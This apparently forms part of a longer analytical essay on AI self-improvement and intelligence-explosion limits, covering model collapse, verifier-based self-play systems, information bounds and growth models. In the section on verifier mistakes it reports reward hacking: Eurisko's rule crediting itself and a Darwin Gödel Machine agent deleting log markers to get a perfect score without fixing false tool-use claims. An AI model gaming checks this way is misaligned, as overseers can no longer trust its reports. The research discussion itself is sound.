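Natural selection has kept improving designs for billions of years, but for a long time programs built to improve themselves soon stalled. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that after half a century of failed attempts, many AI researchers dismissed the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy". They based this judgment on experience with such programs, not on information theory.

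The best-known examples are Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko. AM, from the 1970s, began with about a hundred concepts from set theory and some 250 rules of thumb for varying concepts and rating how interesting the results were. It rediscovered the natural numbers and the primes, then produced less and less of interest. Lenat blamed the fixed rules of thumb, which suited sets better than numbers, so he designed Eurisko to change its rules as well as its concepts, but it also stalled. Hall finds it ironic that people cite these two programs most often, because they came closest to the kind of learning that researchers wanted.

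In 1983 Lenat and John Seely Brown explained what had happened. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a programming language whose basic operations resemble those of mathematics, so a small change to a program often produced another meaningful concept. As the programs grew longer, a smaller share of the changes produced meaningful concepts, and AM's search became nearly random.

Hall asks whether a program that reaches some level of ability, which he calls universality, can improve itself without limit. Besides the record of failures, he gives two arguments against this. First, no known animal has this ability. Chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build an artificial chimpanzee, and people's understanding of the world also becomes fairly fixed in adulthood. Second, every learner must favour some hypotheses over others. A stronger bias makes it learn faster but narrows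 what it can learn, so any learner fast enough to be useful may be limited.

On the other side, Hall points out that Solomonoff's ideal predictor can find any computable pattern, and that nothing seems to stop computable predictors from approximating it better and better. He also argues that if AM's problem were universal, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. People have nearly the same genes as chimpanzees but have spread across the planet by inventing things, which suggests to him that our ancestors crossed some mental threshold.

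Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing example of a self-improving system. Each scientist has a limited memory and lifespan and may cling to a wrong idea. But others can start from different assumptions, and science as a whole has no apparent limit to what it can learn. Hall concludes that unlimited improvement is possible, because a machine with human-level intelligence could be copied to form a community of machine researchers.

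The example is good evidence against the bootstrap fallacy, but it doesn't refute premise 1 of the information objection. Scientists do experiments, so a scientific community is an open system. If machine researchers can also do experiments, premise 2 is false for them.

Hall expected any takeoff to be slow because it would need a community of machines at the level of research scientists. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That was a poor guess, since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's new code.

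### Training on unchecked text

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes by drawing tokens according to these probabilities. A second model trained only on text written by the first would become an exact copy of it if the text were unlimited and the learning perfect. In practice the text is finite, so the second model is usually worse than the first.

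Suppose a word makes up one token in a thousand, and the first model writes 1,000 tokens. The word has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing. If it doesn't appear, a successor that learns the frequencies in that output exactly will give it a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it. This is the same process as the random loss of gene variants in a small population without selection. If every generation writes N tokens, the chance that two randomly drawn tokens differ shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/N each time. Eventually only one token is left, and each token's chance of being the one left equals its original share.

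In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) used the term model collapse for the decline that occurs when models are trained on the output of earlier models. Rare events disappear first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original data. They attribute the decline to finite samples, models that can't represent the true distribution, and learning procedures that don't find the best fit. They also proved that if each generation fits a bell curve by estimating the mean and variance from a fixed number of samples drawn from the previous generation's curve, the variance shrinks to zero, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

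They then tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on text from Wikipedia. They measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has at each token, so lower is better. Training on the real text reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. The model then generated a continuation of each 64-token block of the training text, and the next generation was trained on these continuations. Over nine generations, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation was also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

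*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of keeping the old data. Language models of 9 to 125 million parameters were trained on simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the error rose and the text became incoherent, with phrases like "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant" by the eighth generation. When new stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. The larger size of the accumulated data set doesn't fully explain this result, since a purely synthetic data set of the same size still made the models worse, though more slowly.

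In a simple linear model, if each generation's data replace the previous generation's, every generation adds an error of the same size, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. If data accumulate instead, generation i adds only about 1/i² as much, because its data are a small part of a growing collection. The total error then stays bounded, since the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The result was less clear for images of faces, where error still rose slowly with accumulated data and details such as glasses disappeared.

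More recent work treats the outcome as a matter of degree. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulating data prevents it only under certain mathematical conditions. The disagreement is partly over what counts as collapse. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term only when the error grows without limit, while others use it for milder damage.

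Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, found the exact dividing line for bell curves when real and synthetic data accumulate together and nobody can tell them apart. Let rₜ be the share of real data in batch t, and let wₜ be the batch's share of all the data collected by then. The estimates converge to the truth if and only if

Σ rₜwₜ = ∞

With batches of equal size, wₜ is roughly 1/t. Any constant share of real data, however small, is then enough. The share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. A share that falls like 1/log t is enough, but one that falls like 1/√t is not.

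Convergence may be very slow. Turgeman and Tirer show that the estimated mean converges at the best possible rate if less than half of each batch is synthetic, but arbitrarily slowly as the synthetic share approaches 100 per cent. If all the data after the first real batch are synthetic, the mean's expected squared error never exceeds twice its value after that batch, but it doesn't shrink to zero. The theorem doesn't cover language models, although experiments with an image generator showed a similar pattern.

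The data-processing inequality implies that keeping the original data preserves what a system knows about the world but doesn't add to it.

### Zenil's case against a singularity

The computer scientist Hector Zenil has turned model collapse into an argument against an intelligence explosion. An early version of Zenil's *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (2026) describes generation t of a model by Qₜ, the distribution of its outputs. The real data have the distribution P, and the next generation learns from the mixture

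αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

where αₜ is the share of fresh real data. Zenil assumes that each model learns by matching this distribution as closely as possible, and that αₜ approaches zero as the machine becomes more autonomous.

One theorem shows that without real data, diversity falls on average until little is left, provided each generation fits a finite sample of the previous generation's output and is flexible enough to overfit it. In another theorem, about drift, every generation makes a small random error in the average of its outputs. Real data pull the average back towards the truth, but this pull vanishes as αₜ, the share of real data, goes to zero, so the errors build up like the steps of a random walk. Zenil concludes that a machine trained in this way cannot keep improving, and that a singularity based on such training is impossible.

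The drift theorem assumes that each generation's error stays the same size. If data accumulate, the errors shrink, and Turgeman and Tirer show that a model can converge to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero. An autonomous machine can also use outside evidence. A later version of the paper accepts this and adds that such a machine might design better experiments as it becomes more capable.

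When a system learns only to match the distribution of its own output, its training doesn't favor good answers over bad ones. The theorems show that such a system doesn't improve, but they don't apply to one that tests its answers and keeps the best. Zenil states this limit explicitly in both versions of the paper and exempts systems with fixed rules and an outside evaluator, including AlphaZero.

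The versions contradict each other about the data-processing inequality. The early version recommends searching for short programs that reproduce the data and says this escapes the inequality, because a preference for short programs brings in outside information. For example, the shortest program that prints 2, 4, 6, 8 might go on to print 10 and 12, which were not in the data.

This is a mistake, because a preference for short programs is the same whatever process produced the data, so it carries no Shannon information about which process it was. It may lead to the right guess where another method fails, but by making better use of the evidence. The later version corrects the mistake and says that these methods are "not exceptions to information conservation". More computing time lets a search reach more hypotheses but doesn't create information.

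Experiments in the later version illustrate both points. Zenil chose 48 targets from a collection of 11,250 simple rules that generate strings of bits. Each method saw the first 16 bits of a string and had to predict the next 64. A small neural network got 54 per cent right, hardly better than guessing. A search through the collection for rules that matched the 16 bits got up to 75 per cent right. It did best when it gave all the matching rules equal weight, so its success didn't come from preferring short ones. The search also had an unfair advantage, because the collection contained the right rule for each target.

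In another test, the search began with eight bits and added one more in each of 14 rounds. When it added its own predictions, its accuracy on later bits stayed at 54 per cent. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when it received a true bit from a random position, and to 100 per cent when it could choose the most informative position. In all three cases, the chosen rule agreed perfectly with the evidence the search had accepted, so that agreement did not show whether accuracy had improved.

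The verifier in Zenil's test served as a source of data, because it supplied the true bits. Picking one rule out of 11,250 takes up to 13.5 bits, and the eight starting bits weren't enough. The missing information was a contingent fact, so the test doesn't show what a machine can achieve by checking its own work when it already has the facts it needs.

### Adding a verifier

If a model solves one problem in ten and a program discards the wrong solutions, the remaining ones are better training material than the model's usual output. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on checked synthetic data worked much better than training on unchecked data, and sometimes better than training on the full set of human-written data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows the difference with handwritten digits.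 After 40 rounds of training on its own images, a model with a verifier still produced clear digits, while one without produced badly degraded ones.

Absolute Zero, a 2025 system by Zhao and colleagues, also makes up its own problems. According to *SPADE* (2026), one language model both proposes and solves puzzles about short computer programs. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Running the programs shows whether its answers are right. The model gets a larger reward for proposing puzzles it solves less often, but no reward for puzzles it never solves. The only example at the start was a program that returns its input unchanged.

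R-Zero, also from 2025, doesn't use a program to check answers. One copy of a model sets questions and another answers each several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. In tests reported in *J-Zero* (2026), R-Zero's performance peaked in the second round and then declined. The R-Zero paper had reported that the most common answer was right 79 per cent of the time in the first round but only 63 per cent in the third, as the questions got harder.

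J-Zero, which adds a third role, a judge that learns along with the others, kept improving for all ten rounds of its test. Some of the judge's training examples include answers better than the model can give in one attempt, apparently obtained by splitting a task into smaller ones. Leaving out these examples reduced the final score by 1.64 points. The judge therefore learns part of its standard from answers produced with extra computation, much as AlphaZero's network learned from a search that looked further ahead than the network could.

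*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies self-play to optimisation problems described in words. Its system, OPT-Zero, trained without expert-written examples, using optimisation software as a check.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves programs instead of retraining a model. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, people write the instructions, a first version of the program and an evaluator that scores new versions. Language models suggest changes, the evaluator runs and ranks the results, and the best programs become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve also keeps some variety among its programs so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve with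 TTT-Discover, a newer system that also adjusts the model's parameters to the problem it is working on.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, another 2025 system, comes closer to self-improvement because the program it changes is a coding agent that can edit its own code. It tests each new agent on a set of programming tasks, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof that a change helps. It keeps an archive of agents, including some that aren't the current best. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the archive as a growing tree in which many lines of descent can continue in parallel. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), the language models inside the agents are frozen, so only the code around them changes.

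| System | Fixed at the start | What the verifier supplied | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | A trained language model, three types of puzzle, one trivial program | The results of running programs | 10.2 points higher on average in maths and coding, for a model of 7 billion parameters |
| R-Zero | Two copies of a trained language model | The model's most common answer | 6.5 points higher in maths for a model of 4 billion parameters, but a later test found a decline after round two |
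| J-Zero | A trained language model and a method for training the judge | The judge's comparisons of answers | 9.47 points higher on tasks with checkable answers and 11.23 on others |
| OPT-Zero | A trained language model and optimisation software | Results from the software | 90.3% correct on average, compared with 79.8% when the solving model was not trained |
| AlphaEvolve | Language models, a first program, human instructions | A score for each program | Two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers multiplied in 48 multiplications instead of 49 |
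| Darwin Gödel Machine | Frozen language models, a simple coding agent, programming tasks | Test results on the tasks | From 20% to 50% of tasks solved |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's successors have reached higher scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that two 2026 systems solved 56.7 and 78.3 per cent of a set of 60 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. But these systems used different language models, and with only 60 tasks, chance can easily shift a score by five points. The figures therefore don't show how much of the progress came from better self-improvement.

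Other successors change more of the process. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants do, since the agent that programs best may not be the best starting point for further changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents as a system whose procedure for making changes can itself be changed. Hyperagents therefore meets a condition for recursive self-improvement that AlphaEvolve doesn't.

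AlphaEvolve has made a small contribution to its own successors, however. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a faster way to do part of the calculation used to train Gemini, the family of models it runs on. This cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

Absolute Zero is the clearest test of the information objection. The software that runs its puzzles is part of the initial specification and adds no facts about the outside world. Like AlphaZero, the system is closed in the strict sense if its random numbers come from a formula. Its performance improves anyway, because running programs reveals consequences that the model couldn't previously work out. However, the starting model had learned from a huge amount of human text, so the experiment doesn't show how far a system could get without that text.

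The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to interpret. It created 80 agents in its main experiment, and choosing the best of 80 supplies at most 6.3 bits of information. The language model also read test logs, which supplied more. But the model wrote the new tools, and it had learned to program before the experiment began, so much of the design information in the final agent probably came from that earlier training.

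### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Absolute Zero trains its model by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. The model has to produce a good answer before it can earn a reward, so this method might seem unable to teach it anything new.

In 2025 Yue and colleagues tested this by letting models answer each question many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

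1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that is right 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and is almost certain to succeed in 1,000. Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models on a single attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The original models could sometimes solve almost every problem that the trained models could. Training made good answers more common but also made the models less varied, so they never found some answers that the original models occasionally did. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did let models solve new problems.

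ProRL, a study from the chip company Nvidia in the same year, reached a different conclusion. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on a mixture of maths, code, science and logic puzzles. They also took measures to keep its answers varied. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed in every attempt, and it improved most where the original had been weakest.

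Later work partly supports each side. Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a model may reach the right number by faulty reasoning, especially if it has hundreds of attempts. When they also required correct reasoning, the trained models kept their lead. *The Invisible Leash*, another 2025 study, found that training sometimes made new solutions appear but more often made old ones disappear.

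Zenil adds indirect evidence from a test in which language models continued strings of digits. The test measured how a model spreads probability over the rules that could have produced a string. On one scale, a model with 14 billion parameters scored 0.06 before further training, 0.07 after training to follow instructions and 0.11 after training to reason. The differences between model families were much larger. But the result covers only one way of presenting the digits, and a model can get much better at maths without changing how it continues them.

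The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost every possible text a probability above zero, so in a sense it can already produce any proof or program. If training raises the chance of a right answer from 1 per cent to 90 per cent, it has supplied about 6.5 bits of information, and a user could have got the same answer by asking the original model a few hundred times. Raising the chance from one in a trillion to 90 per cent takes about 40 bits. Nobody could have found that answer by asking the original model, so in practice the ability is new.

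A model would almost never earn a reward for such an answer by luck. Training can reach it only through easier problems that teach useful steps, just as the fish in Worden's example could evolve an organ of 40 bits only if each stage was useful on its own. This may be why ProRL's long training on varied problems found answers that shorter training did not. How much reinforcement learning adds therefore depends on the problems and the length of training, and the early results don't establish a general limit.

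### Learning the verifier's mistakes

A verifier's mistakes become part of what the system learns. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If a model is right 10 per cent of the time, 69 per cent of the accepted answers are right. If the problems get harder and the model is right 1 per cent of the time, only 17 per cent of the accepted answers are right, even though the verifier has not changed. The verifier therefore has to improve as the system sets itself harder problems.

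Systematic mistakes do more damage than random ones. If a verifier always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind more common. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* proves a version of this for a simple statistical model. Checking the data improves the estimate at first, but after many rounds the estimate settles on whatever the verifier treats as true, so further training can't remove the verifier's bias.

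Eurisko had this problem more than 40 years ago. It rated its rules by how much they had contributed to valuable discoveries, and one rule got a high rating by adding its own name to the list of contributors. The Darwin Gödel Machine did something similar in an experiment meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used their tools. The test looked for markers in the agents' logs, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the code that printed them, without fixing the false claims.

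Using another AI model as the verifier may not help if both models make the same mistakes. In Zenil's test with digits, models from the same family tended to depart from the expected predictions in more similar ways (average correlation 0.47) than models from different families (0.29). Zenil treats the comparison as exploratory, partly because he chose it after seeing an earlier result.

Chen and colleagues describe research that found self-play usually collapses unless the system controls what enters its training data and ties its rewards to something real. For this reason, some systems have groups of models evaluate each other. Formal checks are more reliable but cover less. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem states what its author meant.

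Another precaution is to hide the final test from the system. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes a system called AIDE² that keeps a change to its own code only if the new version passes a hidden test. This makes it harder to tailor a change to the test. But each decision to keep or reject a change still reveals up to one bit about the test, so after enough rounds a system can start to fit the hidden test's mistakes as well.

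## What the argument implies for an intelligence explosion

Real AI systems run long computations, test their results and take in data from outside, so their initial specifications put no fixed ceiling on what their successors can do. The log n bound on closed machines still holds. But Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the bound would rule out an intelligence explosion only if a machine had to become more complex in isolation to do anything important, an idea he calls "blatantly false".

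The objection may still be right about speed. A machine has to wait for any fact that it needs but can't work out, and if it has to wait often enough, its improvement may never become explosive.

### Where new design information comes from

The table lists the main sources of design information for a machine that is already running.

| Source | What it provides | What sets the rate |
|---|---|---|
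| Computation | Consequences of what the machine already has | The speed and amount of hardware, and how well the machine searches |
| Verifiers | Which candidates meet a standard | The cost of each test, the verifier's error rate and the quality of the candidates |
| Experiments | Facts the machine could not have worked out | How long an experiment takes, how many can run at once and how much each result reveals |
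| Existing data | Facts that people or other machines have recorded | Access, reading speed and how much of the data is new and relevant |

These categories overlap. A proof checker inside the machine is a form of computation, but an engineer who accepts or rejects designs can bring in outside information, as an experiment would.

A pass-or-fail test provides one bit of information if both results are equally likely, and less otherwise. If a candidate has a 1 per cent chance of passing, the test provides 0.08 bits on average, because the result is nearly always predictable. A machine whose candidates rarely pass therefore learns slowly, even from a perfect verifier.

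Experiments can be slow for physical reasons. Yudkowsky observes that particle physicists depend on accelerators that are expensive and take a long time to build, and that astronomers who thought twice as fast would gain little because they would still have to wait for telescope time. Pure mathematics depends almost entirely on thinking. He argues that most research is closer to mathematics, and his evidence is that most laboratories close at night. If their instruments were the bottleneck, somebody would keep them running, as astronomers do with telescopes.

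This is good evidence about researchers who think at human speed, but if machines thought a thousand times faster, instruments might become the bottleneck in many of the same laboratories. Yudkowsky expects investment would then shift to faster instruments, but he accepts that building them takes longer than rewriting an algorithm.

### What a thousand experiments can do

Suppose a machine can run 1,000 experiments that each pass or fail. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records of the results, so the experiments supply at most 1,000 bits. By the same reasoning as for the log n bound, the final design's Kolmogorov complexity can exceed the machine's by only about 1,000 bits, plus the small amount that bound allows.

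Suppose a design is a billion bits long and each experiment can settle one bit. If the machine has no information about which bits are right, 1,000 experiments are almost useless, because they can settle only one bit in a million. But if the machine can already work out everything except 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, the same number of experiments can settle all of them, which picks out one design from about 10³⁰¹.

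The machine will do much worse if it can test only complete designs. If one in a thousand of its candidates works, it has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one working design in 1,000 tests, but identifying that design supplies only about 10 bits of information.

Testing may need to supply only 10 bits, however. Suppose only one in 2^1,000,000 possible designs meets the standard. A blind search would never find one, but if one in a thousand of the machine's candidates meets the standard, the machine has supplied all but 10 of the million bits of functional information before the first test. It may have got those bits from earlier data, earlier tests or computation.

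Many experiments also provide more information than a pass or a fail. A measurement that can distinguish a million values provides up to 20 bits. The number of bits also doesn't determine how much a machine gains from them. Goetz compared early and late evolution and suggested, on weak evidence, that a little added information can greatly increase capability.

### Why outside information might be a serious brake

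Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from a simple model of self-improvement by the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

dI/dt = O/R

Here I is a system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If the system works on itself, O rises with I. With a constant R, intelligence then grows exponentially. Benthall considers what happens if R rises as well:

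dI/dt = (aI + b)/(cI + d)

As I increases, the right-hand side levels off at a/c, so intelligence eventually grows linearly. A system twice as intelligent puts in twice the effort, but the next improvement is also twice as hard, so it gains no more per year than before.

To find out whether R would rise, Benthall looks at prediction, which any self-improving system needs. In his model, an ideal predictor revises its beliefs by Bayes's theorem, so there are only four ways to predict better:

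1. The system can calculate more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
2. It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
3. It could start from a better prior, but it can't find one by thinking, because the prior is by definition what it believes before it learns from data.
4. It can get more informative data, but only by interacting with whatever it wants to predict.

Benthall concludes that a system can't sustain an intelligence explosion by changing its algorithms alone. It would need better hardware and data, and how hard these are to get depends on its surroundings. He therefore thinks people who worry about AI should pay more attention to who can collect and store data.

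He is right that thinking can't replace missing facts. But the argument doesn't show how close real machines are to the first two limits. Exact Bayesian reasoning takes far too much computation for most real problems, so there may be a lot of room for better approximations.

Chess shows how large such gains can be. According to figures in Yudkowsky's paper, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, was rated around 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. On the usual scale, the later program should score about 95 per cent against Deep Blue. The rules of chess had not changed, so the programmers needed no new facts about the game.

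Benthall also lists the difficulty of getting data as unknown, so the straight-line growth he describes is one possibility. He says the argument is not decisive.

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, made a broader case in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky quotes much of it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

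Chollet argues that a brain is intelligent only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had little knowledge to build on. In his view, if only the brain improves, other parts of the system soon become bottlenecks, so minds and their environments have to develop together. He thinks this is why science has advanced at a roughly steady pace even though its tools keep improving.

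If Chollet is right, a self-improving machine can't advance far unless its surroundings advance too, because most of what it needs to become more intelligent comes from them.

### How much a machine can infer from little data

Yudkowsky agrees that every learner needs some experience of its particular environment, but he replies that this doesn't mean it needs a lot of experience or a long time to get it.

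His example is Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to predict the tosses of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads equal to

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

The rule's estimate starts at 50 per cent. If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, a typical run of 200 tosses has 146 heads, which brings the estimate to 72.8 per cent. Recording those 200 tosses takes about 172 bits using the rule and 168 using a predictor given the true bias from the start, so having to learn the bias adds only about four bits.

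In Yudkowsky's example, the learner is missing only one number. If a better machine design depends on a million unrelated facts, its designer has to learn all of them. The example shows that a general learner can be efficient, but the number of facts left to learn varies by field.

He also uses Go to answer the point about culture. People become masters by studying a tradition built over many generations, yet AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it after three days of playing against itself. This is strong evidence that a machine doesn't always need the culture people need. But AlphaGo Zero had the complete rules of the game, and nobody has such rules for a chemical plant or a market.

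Human children have nearly always grown up among other people, so natural selection would not have favored brains that could develop in isolation. Yudkowsky infers that we can't tell from children who grow up alone how much information an intelligent mind has to get from its surroundings.

Yudkowsky thinks a fast machine would behave like a civilisation with a slow internet connection. It would draw every possible inference from the data it had and look for the quickest way to get better instruments. In 2013 he suggested that it might work out how proteins fold, order custom proteins from a laboratory by email and use them to build molecular factories. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since become very good at predicting protein structures, and no such factories have followed. He was writing about a much more capable machine, but AlphaFold shows that predicting structures well isn't enough to build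 them.

A reply to Troynikov lists three things that a machine could do but hasn't yet done. It could draw further inferences from what it already knows. It could study more of the existing data; when the reply appeared, its author believed that no AI had watched all 100,000 years of video on YouTube. It could also carry out far more plans at once, for example by doing many remote jobs while starting new projects.

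A thousand copies of a machine, each watching at a hundred times normal speed, would finish the videos in a year, but they might find little that helped to design a better machine. A machine can also use up existing data, whereas carrying out plans keeps producing new experience, at the pace of the outside world.

Yudkowsky himself expects this waiting to matter. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, but who have only ordinary computers and can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI research might then go 50 times faster instead of 1,000 times, which would still mean a year's progress in about a week.

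### How growth models treat the question

Like Turing, Yudkowsky uses an atomic pile as a comparison. The pile's chain reaction grows only if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is above 1. For self-improvement, k would measure how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

In the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, the neutron multiplication factor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons from each fission appeared only after a delay, and without them k would have been 0.9946. If k had reached 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky suggests that the need to build new instruments could slow an intelligence explosion in the same way, so that the machine would keep improving but only as fast as the instruments arrived.

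The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), discusses models that adapt equations economists use for the growth of technology. Let A be how efficiently an AI turns computing power into research, and let C be the computing power it has for this purpose. The amount of research labour is then L = CA, and A grows according to

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above 0, because ideas get harder to find. Replacing L with CA gives

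dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, A's percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, this rate rises as A rises, because each improvement increases the research effort by a larger percentage than it increases the difficulty of the next improvement.

For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the percentage growth rate goes up by 15 per cent every time A doubles. If β is 0.9 instead, it goes down by 13 per cent. More generally, if dA/dt = f(A) and f(A) is always positive, growth eventually outpaces every exponential when f(A)/A increases without limit.

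Because A measures efficiency, Ord describes this as an explosion of labour more than of intelligence. A successor that does the same work with less computation may not need any new facts about the world.

The equation has no separate term for outside information, but a shortage could enter it in several places. It would raise β if each improvement required more experiments than the last. It could also limit how much use the machine can make of its labour. Suppose research needs thought and experiments in fixed proportions, and let E be the amount of labour that the available experiments can keep busy. Once L is greater than E, extra thought achieves nothing, and the equation becomes

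dA/dt = δE^λ A^(1−β)

If E is constant, the exponent of A is below 1 no matter how large λ is. A's percentage growth rate then falls as A rises, until the machine finds a way to run more experiments or learn more from each one.

A comment on an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI testing group METR, applies similar reasoning to software. If a team spends half its time writing code and half on other work, and needs both in fixed proportions, even instant coding can at most double its output.

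Thought can often partly replace experiments. Suppose the effective research effort is the square root of L times E, so that quadrupling the labour alone doubles the effort. The condition for acceleration is then λ/2 > β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, progress accelerates if research needs only thought but not if experiments matter this much. Nobody knows these exponents precisely for AI research, and near the borderline a small difference in them determines whether progress accelerates.

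A shortage of information can also lengthen the time each cycle of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. In the continuous equation, capability reaches infinity on a finite date whenever the exponent is above 1. Ord objects that real improvements come in steps. If Tₙ is the duration of step n and ΔAₙ is the gain, capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite

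The steps must therefore shrink toward zero fast enough that their total time is finite. In an example from Solomonoff, computers take two years to double their own speed, then one year, then six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years.

Ord thinks generation times can't shrink to zero in practice. A machine might improve the software around a language model in seconds, but improving the main stage of a model's training takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. The fastest cycles improve only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the rest improves too.

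An experiment that can't be sped up sets a minimum generation time, but progress can still be extremely fast. If the steps in Solomonoff's example can't take less than a month, they reach that minimum within four years. Speed then doubles every month, growing 4,096-fold a year for as long as the doublings last. Ord adds that AI could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, because a decade's progress would then take a year.

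He also lists missing training data among the possible limits on capability. Much knowledge depends on context or is hard to put into words, so an otherwise very intelligent system might be unable to learn certain skills. More computing power may not help in fields where no program can reliably score the answers, the same difficulty that arises in training with a verifier.

### Current evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI

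On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true figure for well-specified tasks could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

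The figure depends partly on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic's earlier estimate, which left out the newest of these models, was about 1.7. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that, in informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company. If the answers were even roughly right, something other than researchers' labour must have been holding progress back.

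OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) measured how often AI agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

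These rates measure labour rather than progress. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that they may also have changed because researchers gave the agents different tasks. OpenAI's version of the Epoch index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year in Epoch's figures since late 2024, but the two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index.

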